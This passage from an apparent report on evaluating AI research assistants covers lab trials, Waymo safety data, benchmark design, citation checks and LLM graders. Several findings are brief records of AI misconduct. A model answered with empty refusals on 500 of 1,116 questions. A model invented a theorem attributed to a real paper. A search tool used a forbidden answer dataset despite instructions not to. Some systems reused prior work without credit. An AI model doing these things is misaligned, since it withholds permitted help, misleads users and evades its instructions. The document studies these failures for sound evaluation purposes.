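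Developers can write code faster without finishing more software. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, compared 718 companies that adopted AI tools at different times or not at all, with data up to March 2026. After companies adopted coding agents, their developers wrote 30% more lines of code. The number of completed tasks and projects did not rise significantly, and the estimates rule out an increase of more than 12%. The faster coding created a queue at the review stage, where reviews took longer and more changes needed revision.

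The newest models still fall short on some real work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two that lead its index of AI capabilities.

### Novices in a laboratory

By 2025 the leading language models were outscoring experts on written tests of biological knowledge, experiment planning and troubleshooting. That raised the worry that they could help untrained people do dangerous laboratory work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in a real laboratory in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*.

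The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, gave them four hours of training in using language models, and then randomly assigned them to two groups. One group could use the web, including YouTube, and the other could also use the leading mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Over eight weeks, in 39 sessions of four hours each, participants worked alone on five laboratory tasks. The people judging success did not know which group each participant was in.

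The main outcome, registered in advance, was completing the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with language models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). So few people succeeded that a substantial effect in either direction is still possible. The confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, which includes a doubling of the success rate.

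The secondary results were somewhat better for the models. The group with access to them did better on four of the five tasks, although none of the differences was statistically significant. The clearest difference was on a task that 68.8% of participants completed with the models and 55.3% completed without them. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, that difference was larger and statistically significant. But this was one of several comparisons, and excluding people who left early can make randomly assigned groups less alike.

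Hong and colleagues also divided the work into 22 steps, and the group with language models was ahead on 21 of them. After seeing the results, the researchers devised an analysis of all the tasks together. In that analysis, the language-model group's success rate on a typical task was 1.4 times the web group's, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models probably helped people get further, but the trial didn't show that they helped more people finish.

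Although the models outscored experts on written tests, they didn't help beginners as much as an expert at the next bench would have, and the participants' logs suggest why. On one task the models often gave wrong technical details, so people who used them ordered materials sooner but were no more likely to order the right ones. Much of the work also depended on manual skill, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. The researchers had chosen models without the usual safety filters, so those filters can't explain the result.

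Over the eight weeks, people without the models became more convinced that a language model would have helped, while people with them became less convinced that theirs was helping. Surveying only the first group would have given a misleading idea of the models' value.

The trial's results apply to models from mid-2025 and to people with a few hours' training in using them. Both models and users have probably improved since, and only another trial could show whether the gap has narrowed.

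### Driverless cars on public roads

A driverless taxi's performance doesn't depend on its passenger's skill, and evaluators can count the outcome that matters most, whether people get hurt. Waymo, which runs such taxis in American cities, has analysed more than 270 million miles of driving without a human at the wheel, up to June 2026. It found that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026).

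This is much stronger evidence than any demonstration ride, because it comes from a very large amount of ordinary service and compares the system with human drivers. But the company did the analysis itself, and the result depends on what counts as a comparable human driver. City streets and freeways have different crash rates, and people don't report every minor crash, so the human figure is the first thing to check behind the 82%. Deaths are also much rarer than injuries, so the same mileage provides less evidence about them.

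On November 11, 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Several had driven into a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says there were no collisions or injuries. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year, while its cars kept giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets. By the end of the month, it had also issued two safety recalls, one of which had no fix yet, Carscoops reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.

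The freeway failures are consistent with the injury figures, because they happened after the period Waymo analysed and would not have counted as injury crashes anyway. A system can have a low average injury rate and still behave badly in an unusual situation, especially if most of its miles come from ordinary streets. To detect such problems, an evaluator would have to report freeways and city streets separately and count serious mistakes that hurt nobody.

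### The cases compared

| Case | Comparator | Date of the systems | What happened in real use | Since then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-written changes | Human changes that projects had merged | Mid-2024 to September 2025 | Acceptance was 24 points below the test score | Unclear |
| Developers' time | The same developers without AI | Early 2025 | Tasks took 19% longer | Probably now a speed-up, of unknown size |
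| Novices in a laboratory | Web access alone | Mid-2025 | No clear effect on completing the work | Unknown without a new trial |
| Driverless taxis | Comparable human drivers | Up to June 2026 | 82% fewer injury crashes, by Waymo's analysis | Freeway rides paused in November 2026 |

In both software and the laboratory, AI helped more with the early stages than with the finished result. Models wrote code that passed its tests but that maintainers would not merge. Companies using AI produced more code but did not clearly finish more projects, and novices using it in the laboratory got through more steps but did not complete the work more often. An evaluator who measured only these intermediate results would have reported a larger benefit in every case.

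The gaps have different causes, and some look easier to close than others. A model can rewrite untidy code once somebody points out the problems, and companies can change how they review it. In laboratory work, improving a model's written answers may help less if a novice lacks manual skill. Waymo's main outcome is already favourable, and its remaining problem is rare situations, which even hundreds of millions of miles of driving may not cover well.

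## Stating the scholarly task and the claim to be tested

The claim "This assistant is good at literature reviews" is hard to test because almost any result fits it. If the assistant misses half the relevant papers, a defender can point out how quickly it found the others. If students using it finish no sooner, the defender can say their reviews are better. Before collecting results, the evaluator has to word the claim so that some results would count against it.

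Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) write in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* that evaluators often start from data they already have. Their example is California's reports on how often self-driving test cars disengaged, meaning that automated driving stopped and a person took over. The counts helped regulators monitor testing, but companies drove different routes in different conditions, so a lower count didn't prove that a car was safer. A library would make a similar mistake if it took frequent logins as evidence that an assistant improves students' reviews.

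### From a slogan to a claim that can fail

The evaluator first identifies the decision that the test will inform, because it determines how much evidence is worth collecting. A library that can cancel a subscription after a month needs less evidence than one that plans to replace its subject librarians. The evaluator then names the users and follows their task from the first question to the finished product. A doctoral student's task, for example, runs from a rough topic to a chapter the supervisor accepts, and the input is the student's own wording. The evaluator compares the system with whatever the student would otherwise use, which may now include a free chatbot.

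The outcome should be something the library cares about, such as the share of important papers that the chapter covers. That outcome determines the unit of analysis, which here is the chapter. If 20 students each cite 50 papers, the library has 20 chapters to compare, not 1,000 independent results.

The acceptable error rate depends on how much harm each error does. Suppose the assistant saves 12 hours per review, but one extra review in 20 misses a paper, and finding that paper late causes 100 hours of rework. The rework adds an average of five hours per review, so students still save seven. If finding the paper late causes 300 hours of rework, the average rises to 15 hours and students are worse off.

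Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical research, has had to make these choices for a real test. Gartlehner's *Cochrane Evaluation of (Semi-) Automated Review Methods* describes a study that compares AI tools with the usual human-only method during 10 to 15 review updates. The unit of analysis is a review task: screening abstracts, screening full texts, or extracting data.

In screening, the study drops a tool if it finds fewer than 80% of the relevant records, or if the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for that share is below 95%. A tool that finds 18 of 20 relevant records can stay, because its interval reaches about 97%. One that finds 180 of 200 has the same success rate, but the study drops it because its interval ends at about 93%.

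Gartlehner explains in *What makes Cochrane's new AI study innovative?* that these thresholds come partly from a survey because the field had no agreed standard of "good enough". A survey shows what people expect, which may differ from what a review can tolerate, so the study will also measure how far the tools' errors change a review's findings and conclusions.

### Six kinds of scholarly work

| Task | What a demonstration usually shows | What the real task adds | When an error comes to light |
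|---|---|---|---|
| Finding sources | Relevant papers for a clear question | A vague question, and the papers missing from the list | An invented reference, in minutes; a missing paper, perhaps when an examiner names it |
| Summarizing | A fluent summary of one paper | Many papers that disagree | When somebody reads the originals |
| Proposing ideas | One promising idea | Choosing among many ideas and carrying one out | After weeks or years of work |
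| Analyzing data | Working code on a clean dataset | Messy records and a choice of methods | A crash, at once; a wrong method, perhaps when others repeat the study |
| Checking arguments | One planted mistake, found | Unstated premises, and sound arguments that need no correction | In formal proofs, at once; elsewhere, perhaps never |
| Reviewing | A report with some good points | Deciding which points matter | After an author's reply, or years after a wrong rejection |

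Each task needs its own test. In *A Multi-Task Evaluation of LLMs' Processing of Academic Text Input*, Li, Qin and Liu Sheng (2025) gave Google's Gemini Pro 246 articles on information systems. Its summaries were acceptably reliable, but its grades barely separated better articles from worse ones, and its comments offered little insight. Newer models may do better at all of these tasks, but a good summary still wouldn't show that a model can criticize an article well.

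Even within one task, some errors are easier to find than others. In *The AI Research Assistant* (2026), a mathematician recalls that some references an AI suggested did not exist, while others did not support the contributions it credited to them. A catalogue search exposes the first kind of error, but finding the second means reading the paper.

Omissions are harder still to find. In *Real-World Evaluation of an AI Agent Drafting Translational Impact Summaries* (2026), two reviewers corrected an agent's list of findings and added none of their own, so their corrections showed what it had got wrong but not what it had missed. For one part of the job, finding scholars' online profiles, the researchers also had people search separately. In one comparison, the agent and the people each found 82% of the profiles. In another, the agent found 76% and people with AI guidance found 85%. The agent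 found fewer mostly because it could not search Google Scholar profiles.

Whether a tool is suitable also depends on the purpose of the search. According to guidance reproduced by Cochrane, AI search agents are acceptable for getting a sense of the literature, but reviewers should not use them for formal evidence retrieval. The same tool can therefore suit a student starting a project but not a medical review.

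An AI reviewer can miss real problems and raise false ones. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study with 45 scientists, found that about a quarter of the points raised by the best AI reviewer on its benchmark did not hold up (a precision of 75%). That reviewer also raised only 38% of the human reviewers' points that experts had judged correct, significant and well supported. *Can AI Review Improve Paper Drafting?* (2026) found that AI reviews of 20 computer-architecture submissions recovered most of the human comments, especially the severe ones, but also raised many non-issues. The two studies used different papers and different rules for which human comments counted, so the claim that an AI reviewer "finds what human reviewers find" must be defined before anyone can test it.

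Separate tests of the six tasks can still miss problems that arise between them. If a student starts with the wrong sources, even accurate summaries will cover the wrong papers. *From Task Executors to Research Partners* (2025) examined 14 benchmarks for biomedical research and found that all of them test isolated tasks or abilities, whereas real projects run for days, weeks or months.

### Philosophy and other work without a quick check

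Suppose an assistant objects that a paper on moral responsibility uses "could have done otherwise" in two different senses. No experiment will settle whether the objection succeeds, and philosophers may still disagree about it in 30 years. But an evaluator can soon check whether the paper uses the phrase in both senses, whether its conclusion depends on the switch, and whether somebody has already published the objection.

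The remaining question is whether the objection is any good. Judges have to decide that, and the evaluator has to know how often they agree. In the study of AI reviewers, pairs of scientists agreed about 86% of the time on whether a review comment was correct, but only about 60% of the time on whether it was significant. Philosophers judging objections may well agree less often.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) suggests that when nobody knows the right answer, we can compare how often an AI system agrees with a person to how often two people agree. Its example uses 200 invented bids for a contract. Philosophers could do the same with objections, but they would have to allow for agreement by chance. If two judges each call a random 80% of objections weak, they will agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²).

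Agreement also doesn't establish that an objection is correct, since two philosophers may share a mistake and an original objection may look wrong to most specialists at first. A more useful claim might be that authors who don't know the source of their comments revise their arguments in response to the assistant's objections at least as often as to a colleague's. A test can show that claim to be false within a few months, though it measures whether the objections are useful to authors rather than whether they are true.

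### The Argonne methodology

*EAIRA* (Cappello, Madireddy and colleagues, 2025), by researchers led by Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, addresses the same problem for the natural sciences. It divides research into seven tasks, from posing a question to writing the report, and proposes four kinds of evidence. The researchers tested models from 2024 and early 2025, so their methods are more useful now than their scores.

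Multiple-choice questions quickly show how much a model knows across a field. One astronomy set has 4,425 questions, which a language model wrote from 885 review articles. But this format can't show whether a model can plan an investigation or revise a plan that fails. Good questions are also hard to recognize. In a separate set covering several sciences, reviewers who read the same question agreed only 61% of the time on whether to accept it.

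Open-response questions require the model to produce its own answer. One such test, SciCode, has 80 research programming problems divided into 338 steps. The best models solved only 7.7% of the complete problems, although they got many individual steps right. In another test, seven experts rated GPT-4o's answers to questions about a method for making thin films. The average quality score was 3.7 out of 5, but the answers to 36% of the questions received at least one below-average score. These tests reveal weaknesses that multiple-choice tests miss, but the evaluator still chooses and words the problem.

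In a *lab-style experiment*, an expert works through the stages of a research problem with several models, gives each the same prompts, and grades every response. The first three experiments took about 20 hours of interaction and 100 prompts. This method can show where in a project a model goes wrong, but not how often, because each experiment had one expert and one problem.

It can also be hard to say why a model improved. On one computing problem, GPT-4o needed five prompts to reach the key insight, while a version of OpenAI's o1-preview needed one. But that version had special instructions for scientific work, so the change of model may not explain all of the improvement. The solution had also already been published, and an expert who knows the answer may unintentionally steer a model towards it.

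A *field-style experiment* records researchers' own conversations with a model. At a session in November 2024, Argonne staff brought scientific problems to o1-preview and produced 180 conversations. Afterwards, 59% of respondents said such models noticeably improved their productivity, and 51% compared them to doctoral students or postdocs, but only 21% found the solutions notably novel. The conversations show what researchers ask for and where they struggle. The ratings are weaker evidence, since developers in METR's study believed AI had saved them time when it had slowed them down.

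A field-style experiment isn't a field trial. The researchers came to an organized session, and nobody measured what they would have achieved without the model. So none of Argonne's four kinds of evidence, as the laboratory used them, can establish uplift.

### Starting from the people affected

The Argonne methodology starts from the model and asks how well it performs research tasks. CIRCLE, a framework presented at a 2026 conference, starts from the people who will live with the system. Schwartz, Westling and colleagues (2027), in *CIRCLE*, describe six stages, each of which produces a document for the next:

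1. **Contextualize:** ask the people affected what they hope for and fear.
2. **Identify:** turn those concerns into things an evaluator can observe, and plan the tests.
3. **Represent:** run the tests with a realistic range of people.
4. **Compare:** analyze the results against the original concerns.
5. **Learn:** explain the findings to the people who must act on them.
6. **Extend:** keep monitoring as the system and its uses change.

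Their example is a school where people worry that teachers will rely too much on a chatbot. "Relying too much" is vague, but an evaluator can count how often teachers check a chatbot-written quiz against the learning goals. In the university library, supervisors might worry that students will cite papers they haven't read. The evaluator could pick five references from each student's chapter and ask the student to explain them without notes. An evaluator who started from Argonne's seven tasks would probably not have thought of this test, because it measures the student rather than the model.

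The school is hypothetical, and Schwartz and colleagues report no evaluation showing that their process leads to better decisions. They acknowledge that it is slower and more expensive than automated testing and may be more than many single teams can manage. A small library could still do the first stage in an afternoon by talking to a few students, supervisors and librarians before choosing what to measure.

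### Writing down how the evidence supports the claim

Neither approach guarantees that the evidence supports the final decision. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) asks evaluators to write down what they infer from the score, the conditions under which that inference holds, and the evidence for and against those conditions. If the evidence is weak, they must narrow the conclusion.

The argument often has several steps, and it can fail even when each step is sound, as Reynolds (2026) points out in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*. Suppose a benchmark finds that 10% of an assistant's references are wrong, and a separate study finds that librarians catch 80% of the wrong references in students' work. Only 2% of the assistant's references will remain wrong if librarians catch its errors as often as they catch students'. But students' errors may be misspelt names, while the assistant's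 are real papers that don't support the point. If librarians catch only 30% of those, 7% of the references will remain wrong.

To combine two studies, the evaluator has to check that they cover the same system, people, conditions, outcome and period, or collect evidence that the differences don't matter. Reynolds gives an example from law, where vendors advertised research tools as free of hallucinations because of how they had built them, but a later evaluation found hallucinations on more than 17% of queries.

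The written record should also include who ran the test and with what settings. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) analyzed about 100,000 published results and found that 96.5% lacked at least one detail needed to reproduce them. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result. The record should list financial interests too. Gartlehner, for example, discloses that RTI International, with which he is affiliated, has invested in Nested Knowledge, one of the two tools in Cochrane's study.

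### Benchmark, experts or field trial

A benchmark is enough when the claim is about the system alone, the right answers are known, and the test inputs resemble those users will supply. For instance, it can measure how often an assistant invents references. It can also rule out a tool early, if the test is no harder than real use.

Experts need to assess work whose quality is a matter of judgement, such as a summary of conflicting studies or an objection to an argument. *Writing literature reviews with AI* (2026) describes a "catch 22" in which judging a review takes the knowledge of the field that the review is meant to supply. The student who asked for the review is therefore a poor judge of what it leaves out. The experts should already know the field and list the important papers themselves before they see the assistant's list.

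Only a field trial can test the claim that people work better or faster with the system, because experts who grade its output can't observe what users ask, which answers they believe or how long they spend checking. A trial is expensive, though, and a library that can cancel easily may reasonably rely on expert grading instead, as long as it doesn't claim to have measured a benefit to students.

### Specification for a literature-review assistant

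The claim is that doctoral students who use the assistant cover more of the key papers in their literature reviews than students without it, with no meaningful loss of accuracy or time. The numbers are examples, and a library should replace them with its own before the test begins.

| Item | Specification |
|---|---|
| Decision | Whether to buy a one-year licence for all doctoral students |
| Users | First- and second-year doctoral students in history, chemistry and medicine, after one hour of training |
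| Task | From a rough topic to a literature review ready for the supervisor |
| Inputs | Students' own topics and wording, in every language they need |
| System | Named version, settings and databases; a new test if the vendor changes the model |
| Comparator | The catalogue, web search, librarians, and any chatbot students already use |
| Main outcome | Share of key papers covered, from a list that two specialists compile for each topic without knowing who had the assistant |
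| Other outcomes | Hours spent, including checking; references that are invented or don't support the text; ability to explain five cited papers without notes |
| Unit of analysis | One student's finished review |
| Acceptable error | No invented references in the finished review; unsupported references at most 2 percentage points above the comparator |
| Cost of error | A missed key paper: up to several months of duplicated work. An unsupported reference: a correction, or a false claim in print |
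| Evidence | Benchmark for invented references, experts for coverage and accuracy, field trial for the effect on students |
| Rule for buying | Coverage at least 10 points higher, with a confidence interval above zero; error limits met; no more than two extra hours per review. Otherwise, don't buy |
| Independence | The library runs the test and publishes all results; the vendor sees neither the topics nor the key papers beforehand |
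| Outside the claim | Other subjects, experienced researchers, and systematic reviews that guide medical treatment |

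## Building benchmarks from real scholarly work

The library's specification uses a benchmark to measure how often the assistant invents references. A benchmark can also show, before anyone pays for a field trial, which kinds of request the assistant handles badly. Both uses depend on tasks that resemble the users' own. To build such a benchmark, an evaluator should:

1. Sample tasks from actual projects, not from whatever is easy to grade.
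2. Keep the inputs as the users had them.
3. Keep the answers where the systems can't find them.
4. Write the scoring rule before seeing any output.
5. Test the graders, including any that are language models.
6. Run each system several times on every task.
7. Publish the failures and the costs along with the successes.

### Tasks and inputs

A benchmark limited to self-contained questions that a computer can mark is easy to score, but it leaves out problems that need context, which are common in research. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) describes one such benchmark, arXivMath, for which a language model wrote questions from the abstracts of papers and rejected any abstract that didn't yield a self-contained problem. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* instead uses a random sample of conjectures that mathematicians had made.

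The library could list every request that doctoral students brought to its subject librarians last year and draw 60 at random. Some will be impossible to score, perhaps because two specialists can't agree on what a good answer contains. If the library drops 20 of the 60 as unscorable, it should report that, because the assistant's score then applies to only two-thirds of the students' requests.

Raw inputs matter because preparing them is part of the work. DeepTech's *AI科学家的最后一关* (2026) describes BioBasicsBench, a set of 100 tasks from real experiments that OpenAI released in November 2026. The models receive gel images, bacterial plates, microscope images and instrument readings. A written description of a gel would be easier to use, but its writer would already have done some of the interpretation. For a literature assistant, the raw input is the student's message, with its typos, half-remembered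 author names and attached notes.

### The Scientific Discovery Evaluation

*Evaluating Large Language Models in Scientific Discovery* (Song, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark built from research projects of interest to experts in biology, chemistry, materials science and physics. The experts broke the projects into 43 scenarios, such as predicting the product of a chemical reaction, and collected 1,125 questions about them. The benchmark measures both the share of questions a model answers correctly and its results on eight whole projects, in which the model proposes a hypothesis, gets the result of a calculation or simulation, and tries again.

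OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 0.86 on GPQA-Diamond, a standard science quiz. On the new questions, it scored 0.75 in materials science, 0.69 in biology, and 0.60 in both chemistry and physics. Its scores varied far more between scenarios than between subjects. It scored 0.85 on planning how to make a molecule but 0.23 (about 7 of 31 questions) on working out a molecule's structure from nuclear magnetic resonance data. A chemist who saw only the 0.60 for chemistry could not tell which of these tasks GPT-5 does well.

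The drop from 0.86 is weak evidence that models do worse on real work than in demonstrations. The two tests use different questions, so the new ones may be harder. The new questions are also in tidy multiple-choice or short-answer form, prepared by experts or with templates, and some came from existing datasets, including GPQA itself. The benchmark covers more relevant knowledge than a quiz does, but a model still doesn't have to deal with a badly framed problem.

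The project results are more informative because they sometimes contradicted the question scores. No model was good at predicting the properties of transition-metal complexes, a class of chemical compounds. Yet three models found the most polarisable of 1.37 million such compounds within 100 suggestions. But models that answered questions about chemical synthesis well often produced invalid multi-step routes, and none beat traditional software. The older GPT-4o did best of the models on the synthesis project. The two projects probably differed because a simulator checked each suggested compound, so a bad guess did little harm, whereas one invalid step ruins a whole synthesis route.

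Song and colleagues also collected the two questions in each scenario that the leading models most often got wrong. All the standard models scored below 0.12 on these 86 questions, while the more expensive GPT-5-pro scored 0.224, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows LLMs still can't do real scientific research*. Some of that gap comes from how the questions were chosen. A group of models will score badly on questions selected because those models missed them, which makes a model outside the group look better by comparison.

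All these scores date from late 2025, and newer models have since replaced the ones tested, so the method is now more useful than the scores.

### Paired tasks

Paired tasks are the most useful feature a benchmark can have for finding a gap between performance in demonstrations and performance on real work. Each pair presents one problem in two versions, one as it arises in work and one tidied up. Both versions have the same answer key, so a consistent difference in scores measures the effect of tidying the problem.

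Suppose a student writes, "need stuff on why people stopped trusting vaccines where I'm from, for ch. 2". After talking with the student, a librarian rewrites this as a request for peer-reviewed studies of trust in childhood vaccination in Poland since 1990. The student confirms the meaning, and two specialists make a single list of key papers for both versions. The assistant gets each version in a new session, so it can't reuse what it found the first time. If, across all the tasks, it finds 80% of the key papers with the librarians' wording and 50% with the students', the rewording adds 30 percentage points. The librarian writes the request without trying it on the assistant, because they might otherwise keep adjusting it until it worked.

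The same method works for other conditions, as long as the evaluator changes only one at a time:

| Condition | Tidy version | Version from work | What the difference measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Librarian's wording | Student's wording | The value of a clear question |
| Sources | Relevant papers supplied | The assistant has to find them | Losses in searching |
| Length | The last step, with correct results from earlier steps supplied | The whole job | Errors carried over from earlier steps |
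| Answer | Multiple choice | The assistant writes its own | Help from seeing the options |

*Are LLMs Ready for Scientific Discovery?* (2026) presents SDABench, a benchmark of scientific data analysis that includes every task in both multiple-choice and open-ended form.

Conditions can also interact. Suppose the assistant scores 90% when it is given a clear question and the papers it needs. Its score drops to 80% if only the question is made vague, and to 70% if the question stays clear but it has to find the papers itself. These losses add up to 30 points, but with both changes the assistant might score only 35%, a loss of 55 points. The extra 25 points come from the combination, perhaps because a vague question does little harm when the assistant already has the right papers. Evaluators should therefore test combinations too, if they have the resources.

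Testing under artificial conditions can also make a system look worse than it is. In *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues (2026) used a published review based on 102 articles that mention the "Spanish plume", a weather pattern linked to severe storms in western Europe. They gave two coding agents, which run on the user's own computer, the same search request with and without a university library login. OpenAI's Codex found 42 of the articles without the login and 82 with it, and Anthropic's Claude Code found 15 and 79.

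Without a login, Codex scored nearly three times as high as Claude Code, but with the login their scores were almost equal. Much of the difference came from which websites each agent could access, rather than how well it searched. The American Meteorological Society's site, for example, allowed Codex in but blocked Claude Code's automated requests. Each agent ran only once per condition, but the gains of 40 and 64 articles with the login are probably too large to be chance.

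Other differences have almost disappeared as models have improved. *SciTrue* (2026) compares how well models check scientific claims against tables and against figures. One of the smaller open models scored 14.4 points lower on figures than on tables, but the difference was only 2.5 points for GPT-5.5 and 1.8 for Fable 5.

### Problems with unpublished answers

If an assistant can search the web, it may find the benchmark's answers there, so unpublished answers are much safer. Al Kalbani and colleagues had to discard a search by Google's NotebookLM because it used the review's public dataset despite instructions not to.

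First Proof, which collects mathematicians' unpublished problems, is the best-developed test of this kind. In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) released ten questions from their own research and kept the answers encrypted for a short time. Anyone could try the questions, but nobody could verify how much help the systems had received. For the next batch, the organisers ran every test themselves. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) explain that contributors could discuss their problems only with AI services that kept no data. Each system then had 24 hours and one attempt at each problem.

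In the third batch, in October 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved seven of ten problems, according to First Proof (2026). ProofCouncil, a program built by academics that calls several models many times and checks their work, solved nine. The only system in the test built on an open-weight model, one that anyone can download, solved none.

These percentages don't show how often the systems would solve a mathematician's next problem. In the second batch, the organisers first tried the candidate problems on several models and dropped two for which the models found an easy route through existing work. None of those models had solved any of the remaining ten. Such screening makes a test harder than ordinary research. But mathematicians had already solved every problem, and in the third batch no proof was longer than 12 pages. This makes the test easier than working on an unsolved problem, which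 may partly explain why GPT-6 Astra did so much worse on the open Erdős conjectures.

The library could use literature reviews that its students have finished but not yet made public. Once the library publishes the results and answers, it will need new tasks. First Proof plans its fourth batch for January 2027, three months after the third.

### Scoring parts of a research project

*AAAR-1.0* (2024) divides an AI researcher's work into four tasks: deciding whether an equation is correct in its context, designing experiments, finding weaknesses in a draft, and spotting unreliable peer reviews. The models tested often listed weaknesses so vague that they could apply to any paper. Scoring models by the number of plausible comments they make would reward this vagueness. One remedy is to ask a reader whether each comment would also fit a different paper in the same field, and to give it a score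 of zero if it would.

For experimental design, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM design high-quality experiments?*, built SCOPE from 300 machine-learning papers. The model gets a paper's task, related work and method, and has to design the experiments. A language model then compares the plan with what the researchers actually did and gives 0 to 5 points for each of six parts:

- the main experiments
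- the ablation studies, which remove one component at a time
- further analyses
- the datasets
- the baselines, meaning the existing methods to compare against
- the metrics

A fatal flaw, such as an invented dataset, reduces the score for that part to zero.

Claude 4.5 Sonnet did best, with 18.6 points out of 30. The models were better at deciding what to test than at choosing datasets, baselines or metrics, and none averaged more than 3 out of 5 on any of those three choices. In another paired design, Liu and colleagues ran the same tasks with web search. For five of the seven models, search made no significant difference, and GPT-5.2's score fell from 18.2 to 16.8. GPT-5.2 reached 20.5 when a more structured workflow separated searching from planning, so the effect of search depended on how the researchers built it in.

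It is hard to judge a score of 18.6 points without knowing what human researchers would score on the same tasks. Two competent researchers may choose different datasets, so SCOPE could penalize a good design for differing from the published one. On the other hand, Liu and colleagues chose papers whose code was popular online, so the models may have seen some of them in training, which would raise the scores.

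The scoring rule also has to cover questions the system doesn't answer. In *Science Edge Evaluation* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 returned empty refusals to 500 of 1,116 questions and got another 274 wrong. Its accuracy was about 31% if refusals count as errors, and about 56% on the questions it answered. The second figure should matter more to a scholar who loses a minute to a refusal but a day to a wrong answer.

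First Proof introduced negative scores for this reason. Its third batch used a scale from −1 to 1, with zero for no answer, according to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026). Anthropic's entry, Siege, declined five of the ten problems and got three of the other five right. A system called MerLean got four right, so it ranks higher by number correct, but Siege submitted only two proofs that fell short.

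A rule can also reward a system for exploiting the test's format. In the test that *SciTrue* describes, claims came in pairs, and a permitted method that used the pairing raised accuracy from 73.0% to 93.5%. Readers don't encounter claims in such pairs, so the extra 20 points wouldn't help them.

### Literature reviews and their citations

Several benchmarks score literature reviews against long lists of criteria. ResearchQA has about 21,400 questions in 75 fields and takes many of its criteria from published reviews, according to *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026). The *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2026) reports that DeepResearch Bench II has 9,430 criteria, which experts spent more than 400 hours reviewing. According to *LitReview Arena* (2026), most benchmarks favour what a computer can easily check, and they measure synthesis coarsely or not at all.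 *LitReview Arena* instead uses the judgements of researchers who know the topic to score reviews, including on how well they map the field and identify gaps.

Al Kalbani and colleagues tested the whole job on one topic. When they supplied all 102 articles, three tools correctly identified the 18 that discussed the Spanish plume in substance. But like the sepsis alarm, the tools also flagged many others. They listed as important 40% to 79% of the 84 articles that mentioned the plume only in passing, so their lists had roughly 52 to 84 entries instead of 18. Two experts, who didn't know which tool had written which text, found the tools' syntheses largely accurate but not very insightful. One of the experts had led the original review, so he knew the literature very well but may have preferred his own way of organizing it.

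To score the citations in a review, an evaluator needs three separate measures:

| Question | How to check | What to report |
|---|---|---|
| Does the source exist? | Look up the title, authors and identifier | Share of references that exist |
| Does it support the sentence? | Read the cited passage | Share of citations that support their sentences |
| Is important work missing? | Compare with a list that specialists made beforehand | Share of the listed works that the review cites |

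Suppose a review has 40 references, each cited once. Of these, 38 exist (95%) and 34 support the sentences that cite them (85%), but the review cites only 12 of the 20 works on the specialists' list (60%). A vendor could truthfully advertise the 95%, but a student who relied on the review would miss eight key works.

The second First Proof batch shows why checking that a source exists isn't enough. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro supported one proof with a theorem it attributed to Proposition 9.1 of a real paper by Larry Guth, the mathematician who contributed the problem. The paper contains no such theorem. The invented theorem was essentially the statement the model had to prove, so the rest of the proof was trivial.

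Missing credit can be harder to notice because the argument may be correct. Three systems solved a problem about Möbius bands by adapting an earlier proof by Richard Schwartz. Two didn't cite his paper, although they even used the same letters as labels. A reader who didn't know the paper would have thought the idea was the system's own.

Referees flagged missing or incorrect references in at least 23 of the 39 solutions in that batch. At least 15 omitted important works, and at least 12 contained a wrong or unsupported citation. By October 2026 the systems had improved, but First Proof's reviewers still found the citations inadequate in six of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions and three of ProofCouncil's.

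In Al Kalbani's searches, Codex missed 59% of the articles when it had no library login and 20% when it had one. The five tools in the main comparison, which did not all have the same access, each missed between 6 and 14 of the 18 important articles. These figures don't show what share of individual references are invented, so the library would have to measure that itself.

Computers can do some of the checking. DeepResearchBench automatically tests whether cited sources support the claims, and reports both citation accuracy and the number of effective citations per task. The count is needed alongside accuracy because a system could reach 100% accuracy by citing a single safe source. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026) adds that a low score for incomplete citations doesn't mean that a system made any up.

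### Language models as graders

People can't read every answer in a large benchmark, so a language model often does the grading. Some grading mistakes are technical failures rather than errors of judgement. *Viva La Vida* (2026) describes three models checking an attempted proof. Two rejected it after finding faults, while the third returned a technical error, which the software recorded as a rejection. The proof was wrong, but the record looked the same as a unanimous rejection. Software should store technical errors separately from verdicts and ask the model again.

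A grader may also check less than people assume. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* used a language model to compare its system's results with the published answers, and states that these grades are not reviews of the proofs. A result could therefore pass if its conclusion was correct but its proof was flawed.

AI graders may favour their own work. In *An Agentic Evaluation Framework for AI-Generated Scientific Code in PETSc* (2026), GPT-5.2 graded the quality of code from three models, including itself. Its own code came last, with 32.6 points against 39.0 and 38.9. This is reassuring, but a neutral grader might have given it an even lower score. The researchers also measured correctness and speed by running the code, which was better protection because it didn't rely on GPT-5.2's grading. In SCOPE, GPT-5.2 graded all the plans and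 ranked its own second, 2.6 points ahead of the third model's. Favouritism would have to account for at least 2.6 points to have changed its rank.

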